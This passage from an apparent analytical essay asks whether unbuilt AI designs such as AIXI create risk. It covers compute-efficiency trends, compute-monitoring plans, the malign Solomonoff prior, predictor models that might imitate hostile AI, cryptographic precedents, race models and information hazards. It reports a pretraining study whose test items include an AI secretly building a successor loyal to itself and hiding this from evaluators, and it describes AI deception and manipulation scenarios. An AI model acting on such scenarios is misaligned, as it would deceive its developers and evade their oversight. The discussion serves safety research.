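The threefold rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI lists estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess, which counts all stages of training, is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At twofold, the $10^{26}$ FLOP capability would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after four years. At tenfold it would need $10^{22}$, which one chip could do in under ten months. At fiftyfold it would need $1.6 \times 10^{19}$, less than the experiments in the 2017 paper used. That is very hard to believe, so progress presumably can't stay that fast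 for four years, even if it was that fast in one of them.

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely say how much compute they used. Researchers compare the compute of old and new models with similar test scores, or the scores of models with similar compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Epoch AI gets a rate of two- to fivefold a year from comparisons like this.

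Much of this improvement may have little to do with the design of the network. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on various combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same switch in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the gain from the text came from better filtering of web pages.

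Changing both together reduced the compute needed by about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. A threefold reduction each year would have added up to 729-fold. Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. They think it mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because it prevented the breakdowns that occur when people scale a network up. A test with small models could not detect this benefit. They also left out synthetic data (training text that other models write), which companies now use widely.

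Developers can also get capability with less compute through *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took only 3% as much compute to train. Distillation helps people who are catching up, because someone has to train the larger model first, and an unbuilt design has no larger model to copy from.

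### Savings that grow with scale

Using a single yearly rate for compute savings means assuming that a better method saves everybody the same proportion. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small Transformers, changing one component at a time and then several together. Most of the improvements since 2017 each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, together cut it by less than a factor of ten at small scale.

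They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text in order. The largest models were tiny, with 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Neither design changed between the two levels. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute because its loss falls faster.

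The other innovation whose value grew with scale was a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more text. Under the rule that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2020, a developer with a hundred times more compute would make the network about 29 times larger and use only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that it was better to increase both tenfold. The two rules give similar results for small networks, but the old rule wastes a lot of compute on large ones.

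Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the new division of compute gave another 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare their contributions using logarithms. By that measure, the first two account for 88% of the total gain.

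At $10^{16}$ FLOP, by contrast, they think better methods may have cut the compute needed by only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better hardware over ten years. People with little compute have therefore gained much less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests.

The result also casts doubt on the factor of 81 in the four-year forecast. If developers built a mixture of experts every year, each time with more compute, the saving over an LSTM of equal ability would grow by about 63% a year. That would look like rapid progress, even though the saving over an ordinary Transformer would stay at about twofold. Today's models trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP are already Transformers, and their developers have already stopped wasting compute on excessive size. Reaching the same capability with 1/81 of the compute by 2030 would therefore require new savings,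 whereas the past rate partly reflects these two old ones.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. They ran no experiments on data and covered no innovations after 2023, which leaves out reasoning models. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, about 6.5 times their total, and they can't explain the difference. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, called the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. It also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

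How much the problem distorts an estimate also depends on the time between the models being compared. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, in which case the growing value of old innovations inflates their figures only slightly. That is plausible, since compute doesn't increase much in a few months, but the argument doesn't apply to public estimates that compare models several years apart.

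### Testing improvements at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues similarly distinguish *compute-independent* advances, which save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, from *compute-dependent* ones, which help little or even do harm at small scale but help at large scale. They measured each advance by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same result. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

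One paper used published results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 from the Transformer and 7 to 11 from a mixture of experts. It classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances brought smaller gains, about 1.7 each for two of them. The paper concluded that a freeze on computing power would slow the improvement of language models but not stop it.

They then trained a small GPT-style network at two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million weights:

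| Change to the network | Type | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word compares itself with only some others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the comparison share memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's internal numbers in range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a better way to represent word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

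The top half of the table shows how a small experiment can mislead. Someone who could test only the smaller network would find that sparse attention nearly doubles the compute needed, and would probably drop it. But in a network a little over twice the size, sparse attention adds almost no compute.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the classification itself. The compute-dependent changes stopped doing harm at the larger size but never showed a benefit by this measure. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes shrank. When Sanderson and colleagues combined layer normalisation and rotary embeddings with a faster way of calculating attention, the gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8. Two sizes this close together can't establish much of a trend. The reported gain for sparse attention also looks wrong. At the larger size, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified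 network, so its gain should be at least 1 by the paper's definition.

Gundlach and colleagues tested a wider range of network sizes, and their results support part of the classification. When they removed several of the newer components together, including rotary embeddings, they found that the saving stayed about the same as the networks grew, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased. In both papers, the advances with the largest gains were among those that need the most compute.

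### The compute it takes to invent something

A government might hope to slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. To find out how much these tests took, Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then looked up the paper that introduced each one and estimated the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

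Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of FLOP. Many of these were faster ways to do a calculation with exactly the same result, so nobody had to train a whole model to test them. Some still needed many chips for a short time. One of them, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if each researcher's compute had been capped. About half would have been possible with a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, and about half with a cap at eight H100s, which is a single server. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American limits on chip exports are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

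He notes that papers describe the experiments that worked, so his totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, which may have used far more compute. They also leave out the earlier research each innovation built on and many of the later tests that showed it still worked at scale. The list covers only the first stage of training and omits the many methods that companies like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep secret. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek invented 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

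Other omissions have the opposite effect. The researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner and perhaps looked for different kinds of ideas. Barnett therefore thinks his method overstates how many innovations a cap would have prevented.

The omission of failures and later tests seems the most serious, given what Gundlach and colleagues found. Barnett counts the Transformer as an innovation that took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which was enough to invent it and show that it translated well. Learning that it would outperform everything else at a million times the scale took several years and much larger runs by other people. A researcher under a compute cap could have an important idea and never find out that it was important, because it looked mediocre in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues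 therefore expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress, possibly by a lot.

The two papers' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Small groups can invent things cheaply, and Barnett's list is good evidence that they often do. Deciding which of their inventions deserve a \$140 million training run is expensive, and the companies that can afford it also learn the most from what small groups publish. Inventing is also getting more expensive. Barnett found that the compute used by innovations that needed a significant amount of it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for these innovations in 2028 will be about $10^{24}$ FLOP, or \$1.4 million at the rental price assumed above.

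### Who lacks the compute, and for how long

The largest AI companies can easily afford the compute for a single run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Renting the compute for such a run would cost about 1.4% of that amount. Compute instead limits how many experiments these companies can run beforehand. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole.

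It does not stop a large country either. The United States has received about 72% of the computing power that AI chips have provided since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China's share is small, but one of its largest data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so Horinger would have the equivalent of about 105,000. At the speed assumed earlier, these could do $10^{26}$ FLOP in four weeks if they were used for nothing else.

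Even $10^{26}$ FLOP may be more than a leading model needs. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less, often far less, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news article 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such plan assumed that publishing algorithmic progress would be safe as long as inspectors watched every cluster big enough to exploit it. Another user replied that the biggest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong commentator guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

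For an individual, the barrier is real but temporary. Suppose somebody can afford one chip at today's prices and wants to match a capability that costs $10^{26}$ FLOP. Starting now would take 7,900 years, so it makes sense to wait. If the same money buys $g$ times as much useful training each year, waiting $w$ years and then starting takes a total of

$$w + \frac{7{,}900}{g^{\,w}} \text{ years}$$

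The total time is smallest if the person waits until the training would take $1/\ln g$ years. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If the threefold yearly fall in required compute also continues, $g$ is about 4.5. The person should then wait a little over six years and train for eight months, for a total of about seven years. If required compute falls at the slower rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, the total is about 12 years. If only the chips improve, it is about 23.

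These figures assume steady rates for far longer than anybody can forecast, but their range shows that the person's wait depends much more on whether methods keep improving for small users than on the exact price of the first run. For the same reason, companies don't train for ten years at a time, since a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI has used a similar model to estimate the longest sensible training run.

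If a developer publishes a model's weights, everybody else can use the model without training it. The network with $10^{11}$ weights described earlier would take one chip about 475 years to train. Once trained, it needs about two operations per weight for each token it produces, so the same chip could in principle generate a page of text in under a second. In practice, the chip would spend most of its time moving weights in and out of memory, and a model that size needs more than one chip.

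Published weights have already made some harmful abilities cheap. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about \$1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A design that nobody has built has no published weights, so whoever builds it first has to pay for the training. If the design needs $10^{26}$ FLOP, only a large company or a state can currently afford that. Everyone else has to wait until training gets cheaper or until somebody releases or steals the weights. A release or theft could happen within months.

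## Ways a design could have effects though nobody builds it

A design that nobody runs can have effects if people or running systems respond to it. An AI system might have learned from text about the design, a program might be predicting what the design would do if run, or people might be worried about it. To assess such a case, one has to identify the system or people involved and check whether they behave differently because of the design.

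### Text about AI as training data

Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, which include novels about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. When a developer later tells a model that it is an AI assistant, its behaviour draws on the descriptions of AI assistants in that text. In 2025 Alex Turner suggested that if most of the text describes *misaligned* AI, meaning AI whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers want, the model may behave the same way. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

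Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training language models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of the text by filtering out nearly everything about AI, along with sinister non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000. Two more models got the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which other language models had written as news articles, research papers, film plots and so on. In one set the AI misbehaved when the stakes were high, and in the other it behaved well.

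The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good action and a bad one. Some questions came from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a system called Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Nobody has built Agent-4, but the question based on it put the model in the same position. The model had to choose between designing a successor that follows the developers' goals and designing one that follows the model's own goals and hides this from evaluators.

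The artificial documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions, and the researchers kept back the rest to see whether any effect would spread. This is how often the models chose the bad action:

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
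| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for Turner's hypothesis because it suggests that training on ordinary writing about AI leads a model to make worse choices. But the filter also removed favourable text about AI, and a model trained on very little text about AI may answer differently simply because it has less information about the subject.

Adding bad examples had a surprisingly weak effect. The rate rose by six points on the situations that the documents covered and not at all on the others. The researchers offered only two answers and presented them in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 50%. A score of 51% is therefore little evidence that a model has learned to prefer misconduct.

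Good examples had a much larger effect, although many of them also described the bad action in detail. In these documents the AI often considers misbehaving and decides against it. So a description of what a dangerous AI might do doesn't necessarily harm a model that reads it. How the AI in the text ends up behaving seems to matter more.

Developers train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, and the benefit of the good examples lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on those examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for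 later training to remove. When they added the bad examples only towards the end of the first stage of training, some of the increase in bad choices lasted.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once because a run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. They note that the questions measure what a model is inclined to do, not whether it could do it. Their further training was also simpler than what leading companies use. Turner has described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

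The amount of text matters too. For each situation, the researchers had about 2,780 documents of misbehaviour averaging roughly 740 tokens, or about two million tokens in total. These artificial documents made up one part in a hundred of the training data in the study. A single research paper of 20,000 tokens would make up only one part in 500 million of a training collection of $10^{13}$ tokens. Nobody knows whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and Tice and colleagues leave this open. If the share matters, one more paper on a dangerous design would have almost no effect, though thousands of stories and articles about treacherous AI might have a noticeable one.

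None of this requires a design that works. HAL 9000 is a film character with no specification that anybody could implement, and it would serve as an example for a model just as well as AIXI would. Any misconduct a model could imitate from AIXI is in the prose surrounding the equation, where people work out that such an agent might take control of its reward, and not in the equation itself.

### Beings inside a hypothesis

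A stranger argument concerns the learning half of AIXI. The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ in AIXI's equation, which favour short programs, define the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. One could imagine using this prior only to make predictions, with no agent attached. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that even this might be dangerous, because some of the programs in the sum could contain intelligent beings who want to influence the prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument in more detail.

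Suppose people use the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and make important decisions based on its predictions. One program that fits the recordings so far computes the laws of physics and then reads off what happens at the camera. Other programs compute entirely different universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. Scientists there might realise that predictors elsewhere give weight to short programs, including the one that computes their own universe. They could then choose an easily described place in their universe and write there exactly what the camera has recorded. A program that computes their universe and reads from that place would keep fitting the data, so it would continue to influence the predictions. Before an important decision, the scientists would write something false there, chosen to make the camera's owners do what the scientists want.

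For this to work, their program must be about as short as the honest one, or its weight will be negligible. Christiano thinks it might be, because the honest program has to specify one camera out of all the places in the universe that a stream of data could come from, and almost none of those places interest anybody. The beings would consider only data that important decisions depend on, which leaves far fewer possibilities.

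With invented numbers, suppose the honest program needs 600 bits for the laws of physics and 400 to locate the camera. The other program also needs 600 bits for its universe and the place where the beings write, but only 380 to pick out their target. The ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{2^{-980}}{2^{-1000}} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

so the prediction would follow the beings almost completely. If the second program needed 1,020 bits instead, the ratio would be one in a million and nobody would need to worry about them.

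Nobody can estimate these program lengths to within 20 bits, and they depend on the programming language, as AIXI's own behaviour does. Some critics doubt that programs of this kind make up most of the prior's weight. One reason for doubt is that the honest program could also contain a short rule for finding places where data matters, which would offset some of the bits that the beings save.

A more practical objection is the amount of computing required. The universal prior is a mathematical definition, so a program can have weight in it without being run. The beings can influence a prediction only if somebody's predictor runs their program or finds out by some other means what it prints. Suppose that simulating one human brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is a guess. Then $10^{26}$ operations, as many as in a very large training run, would simulate about 3,000 years of one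 person's thought. Simulating the evolution of a civilisation from the laws of physics upwards would take vastly more. The program would also have to include the beings' own calculations about the camera and its surroundings. A predictor that limits how long its programs may run, as AIXItl does, would exclude such a program.

The prediction half of the Monte Carlo agent that learned Pac-Man is the closest approximation to the universal prior that Veness and colleagues could run. Its prediction trees are too limited to simulate anyone. A large neural network can represent much more, and training might conceivably produce a part of the network that pursues its own goal. But that would be a fault in a system somebody had built, and one would look for its source in the network rather than in another universe.

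### Asking a predictor what an AI would write

An AI that nobody has built could influence people if a predictor predicted what it would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers a very capable language model that only predicts text. People would use it by describing a situation and having the model predict what comes next. For example, they might give it the title page of a paper from 2040 that solves a problem in AI safety, and have it predict the rest. But if powerful AI systems exist in 2040, one of them may well have written the paper. The best prediction is then whatever that AI would write, and if the AI is hostile, this could include text designed to manipulate the reader.

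More ambitious requests make this more likely. Suppose the model thinks there is a 1% chance that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists somewhere. It also thinks that such an AI would produce the requested paper with probability 0.5, while human researchers would produce it with probability only 0.001, because the problem is so hard. Given that the paper exists, the chance that the AI wrote it is

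$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

If people ask for something that human researchers would have a 20% chance of achieving, the figure falls to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less likely people are to fit a description, the more likely it is that the author it describes isn't a person.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as a drawback to weigh against others. Having the model predict a world where something good has happened, and then copying what people did there, can work much better than hoping for the good thing. According to the paper, this is mainly true if the model's estimated probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists is well below 50%.

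Here too the predictor has to do the computing. A network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can't reproduce the imagined AI's computation step by step if that AI would do far more arithmetic for each word. The network would more likely write what people imagine a superintelligence would write, which it has learned from its training text.

This objection is good but not conclusive, because prediction doesn't always require a simulation. Somebody who has read a hundred letters from fraudsters can write a convincing one without reproducing any fraudster's thoughts. A model can also spend more computing on an answer by reasoning at length first. But a predictor that could reliably write what a superintelligence would write would itself have the abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous, so the people who built it would have built a dangerous system, even if they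 called it a predictor. The predictor might not implement the imagined design in Chalmers's sense, since its internal states could be different, but its output would do the same harm.

The argument also depends on the model being only a predictor. Developers now train models to act as assistants and solve problems, so it's unclear how much today's models answer by guessing who would have written the text. Both arguments about predictors are theoretical, with no experiment like the one on training text.

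### An algorithm that is waiting for a machine

People have reacted to designs that nobody could run, most clearly in cryptography. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that a quantum computer could use to find the prime factors that protect RSA encryption. Quantum computers hardly existed at the time, even in the laboratory.

Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they start again at 2, so the pattern repeats every six steps. Half of six is three, and the third remainder is 8. The numbers on either side of it are 7 and 9. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3, and $7 \times 3 = 21$. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one tries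 another.)

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the pattern. RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, uses numbers with 617 digits, and the number of steps in the pattern can be about as large as one of those numbers. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a blend of 0 and 1. According to *Post-Quantum Cryptography, Explained* (Cintas, 2026), the machine forms a blend of a great many possibilities, and Shor's method makes the wrong answers cancel out and the right ones reinforce one another, like waves in water. This works only for problems with a hidden repeating pattern, such as factoring. The same method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system for agreeing on keys and signing messages online.

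Experimenters have factored 15 and 21 with simplified versions of the method, but nobody is known to have run it on anything like a real key. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that code-breaking quantum computers "remain a technology of the future".

Estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 have nevertheless fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million qubits. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) put the number at 22,593, with a running time of 3.14 days, for a special type of superconducting qubit. A March paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), gives a lower figure in its title, but a faster attack on RSA-2048 would take about 102,000. Algorithmic progress also makes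 AI cheaper to train, but the quantum researchers have made all of theirs without a machine to test it on. The lowest figures can mislead, because they often assume hardware that is harder to make. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that some designs with few qubits might be harder to manufacture well than a larger but simpler machine.

Governments are already replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break. The American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements in 2016 and published the first new standards in 2024. NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* (2026) presents them as protection against computers that do not exist yet. American and British authorities aim to complete the change by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*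 (2026). In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal agencies to the new standards would cost about \$7.1 billion by 2035, not counting national security systems.

Shor's algorithm has also given spies a reason to steal encrypted data that they cannot yet read. The National Security Agency warned in a December 2026 advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A stolen medical record or diplomatic cable may still be sensitive in ten years.

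The latest rush has another cause besides Shor. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's new standards, but both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. They are keeping the methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how close anyone is to using them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets that week. NIST's 2024 standards are better evidence of Shor's influence, because NIST wrote them before anybody knew about these discoveries.

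Another attack from the same weeks is even further from practical use. One of Anthropic's models found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Against the current standards, the attack would take far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls its scale "galactic". CIRG is a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries. Two weeks after Anthropic first showed some of its members the results, the group advised users to choose the highest security level that each application can support, and urged NIST to standardise replacements based on different mathematics. Its reasons were that the attack shows the security of these systems grows more slowly with their size than people had believed, and that somebody may improve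 the attack.

In these cases people learned of a danger from the design early enough to prepare for it. The replacements cost money, but they will protect data from whoever builds the machine, including anyone who might have found the method privately. AI designs have prompted a similar, smaller response in the work on agents with no incentive to fake their reward. Cryptographers had an easier job, though, because they knew exactly which problem Shor's algorithm solves and could base encryption on a different one, whereas nobody knows as precisely what a hostile AI could do.

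### Racing against a rival's design

People can also react to a design by doing something dangerous. In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never did, but this fear was a main reason for the American project. By the end of 1944, American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the work at Los Alamos continued, and the following year the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. The Americans were reacting to a suspected programme rather than a design they had read, and they might have built the bomb eventually anyway.

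Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the danger of such races in a simple mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ measures the enmity between the teams, and at $e = 1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

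Take two teams with $e = 1$ whose capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If nobody knows either capability, each team does best by choosing $s = 0.5$, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose both capabilities are public. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions. The stronger team's level of safety can't exceed its lead, or it would lose the race. The risk is therefore 10% if it leads by 0.9 and 90% if it leads by 0.1. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average risk is about 67%, and both teams are worse off than if they knew less.

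A team can learn from a published design how far a rival has got, and may respond by cutting safety testing on its own, quite different system. That system could then cause a disaster even if nobody ever builds the published design.

The result depends on the assumption that the slightest advantage wins the race outright. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, vary how decisive the race is, so that a small lead might only improve a state's chances. They found that revealing capabilities gives states less reason to take risks if they turn out to be far apart, and more if they turn out to be close. It makes a disaster more likely overall only when the race is highly decisive. In a summary of the same work, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge can prevent a state from starting a dangerous race because it wrongly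 believes it is behind.

A lead in AI development hasn't been very decisive so far. Several companies have AI systems of similar ability, and a lead of a few months hasn't put the others out of business. This could change if an AI with a slight lead can improve itself much faster than its rivals. Both models also treat capability as a single number and safety as a simple choice, and neither is based on data about real laboratories. They are more useful for showing when information might be dangerous than for predicting how often it will be.

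### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko proposed an extreme case in which merely thinking about a possible AI would give it power over people. A future AI that wanted to have existed sooner might punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped create it, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of them. Someone who understood this would have a reason to start helping now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. This made the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills people who look at it.

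The argument has few defenders. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make it exist any earlier, so the AI would be wasting its effort. Roko answered with decision theories in which an agent may carry out a threat because others predicted that it would. But this only works if people can predict the AI's choice accurately, and nobody today can work out what a particular superintelligence would do. People can also refuse to give in to threats, which removes the reason to make them. And for every imaginable AI that punishes people for not helping, one can imagine another that punishes them for helping.

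If some readers lost sleep over Roko's basilisk, it was from thinking about the idea, much as with any frightening story. No AI had to be running, and the argument did not have to be right. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing it also brought the idea to far more people than the original post would have reached.

So far, AIXI has had its effects through readers who wrote papers about it, argued over it on forums and designed agents without its faults. Text about it may also influence language models somewhat, but the evidence comes from small models given far more text than anybody has written about AIXI. No experiment supports the idea that AIXI could act through a predictor.

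## What publishing a design adds to the risk

Publishing a design is an act, and it can have effects even if the design by itself has none. The combination to a safe is harmless as a number, but telling it to a burglar can lead to a theft. In terms of the earlier product, publication leaves a design's conditional danger unchanged but may raise the probability that somebody builds the system.

Publishing changes very little, though, if nobody can build the design or if everybody who could build it already knows it.

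### Recipes, ideas and news

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody draws attention to ideas or data that are already public.

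If an AI system is dangerous, a paper that includes its code, training settings and data preparation is a data hazard. A paper that describes only the general approach is an idea hazard. An article that picks out one forgotten method from thousands and explains why fraudsters would like it is an attention hazard, because it saves people who want to do harm from having to search for the method themselves.

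Knowing that something works can also help people build it, even without any technical detail. Bostrom discusses this under idea hazards, with the atomic bomb as his example. Suppose a company thinks a new training method has a 10% chance of working. Testing it would cost \$10 million and success would be worth \$50 million, so the test would lose \$5 million on average. Then a rival announces that the method works but gives no details. If the company now puts the chance at 80%, the test would gain \$30 million on average, so the company would run it.

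News like this can also be an attention hazard. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret when they announced the weaknesses in cryptography, but everyone who read the announcement learned that there were weaknesses to find.

Trying to hide an idea can also give information away, because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it, and the ban on discussing Roko's basilisk had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

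Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not try to estimate how serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of information, which are often much larger. Anyone assessing a particular publication still has to work out who would gain from it.

### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes judging whether publishing a piece of research makes misuse more or less likely by comparing how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

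Attackers gain only if they can use the research and would not have had it otherwise. So the biggest gains go to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A state with its own leading laboratory may be outside the zone because it could discover a new way of training language models itself, and a burglar who can't program is outside it because he couldn't use the method. A criminal group with two good programmers might be inside it.

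Each part of a publication helps different people. The scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford the training. Publication also helps more people now than it did in 2020, because coding agents can do much of the programming that a paper leaves to its readers, as PaperBench and RECLAIM measured.

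Publishing details of a threat helps defenders if they learn of it in time to act. This works well for most software flaws, because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear attack.

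Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like locks than like software, because AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices. A program might detect the fake voice, but somebody would have to monitor the calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection.

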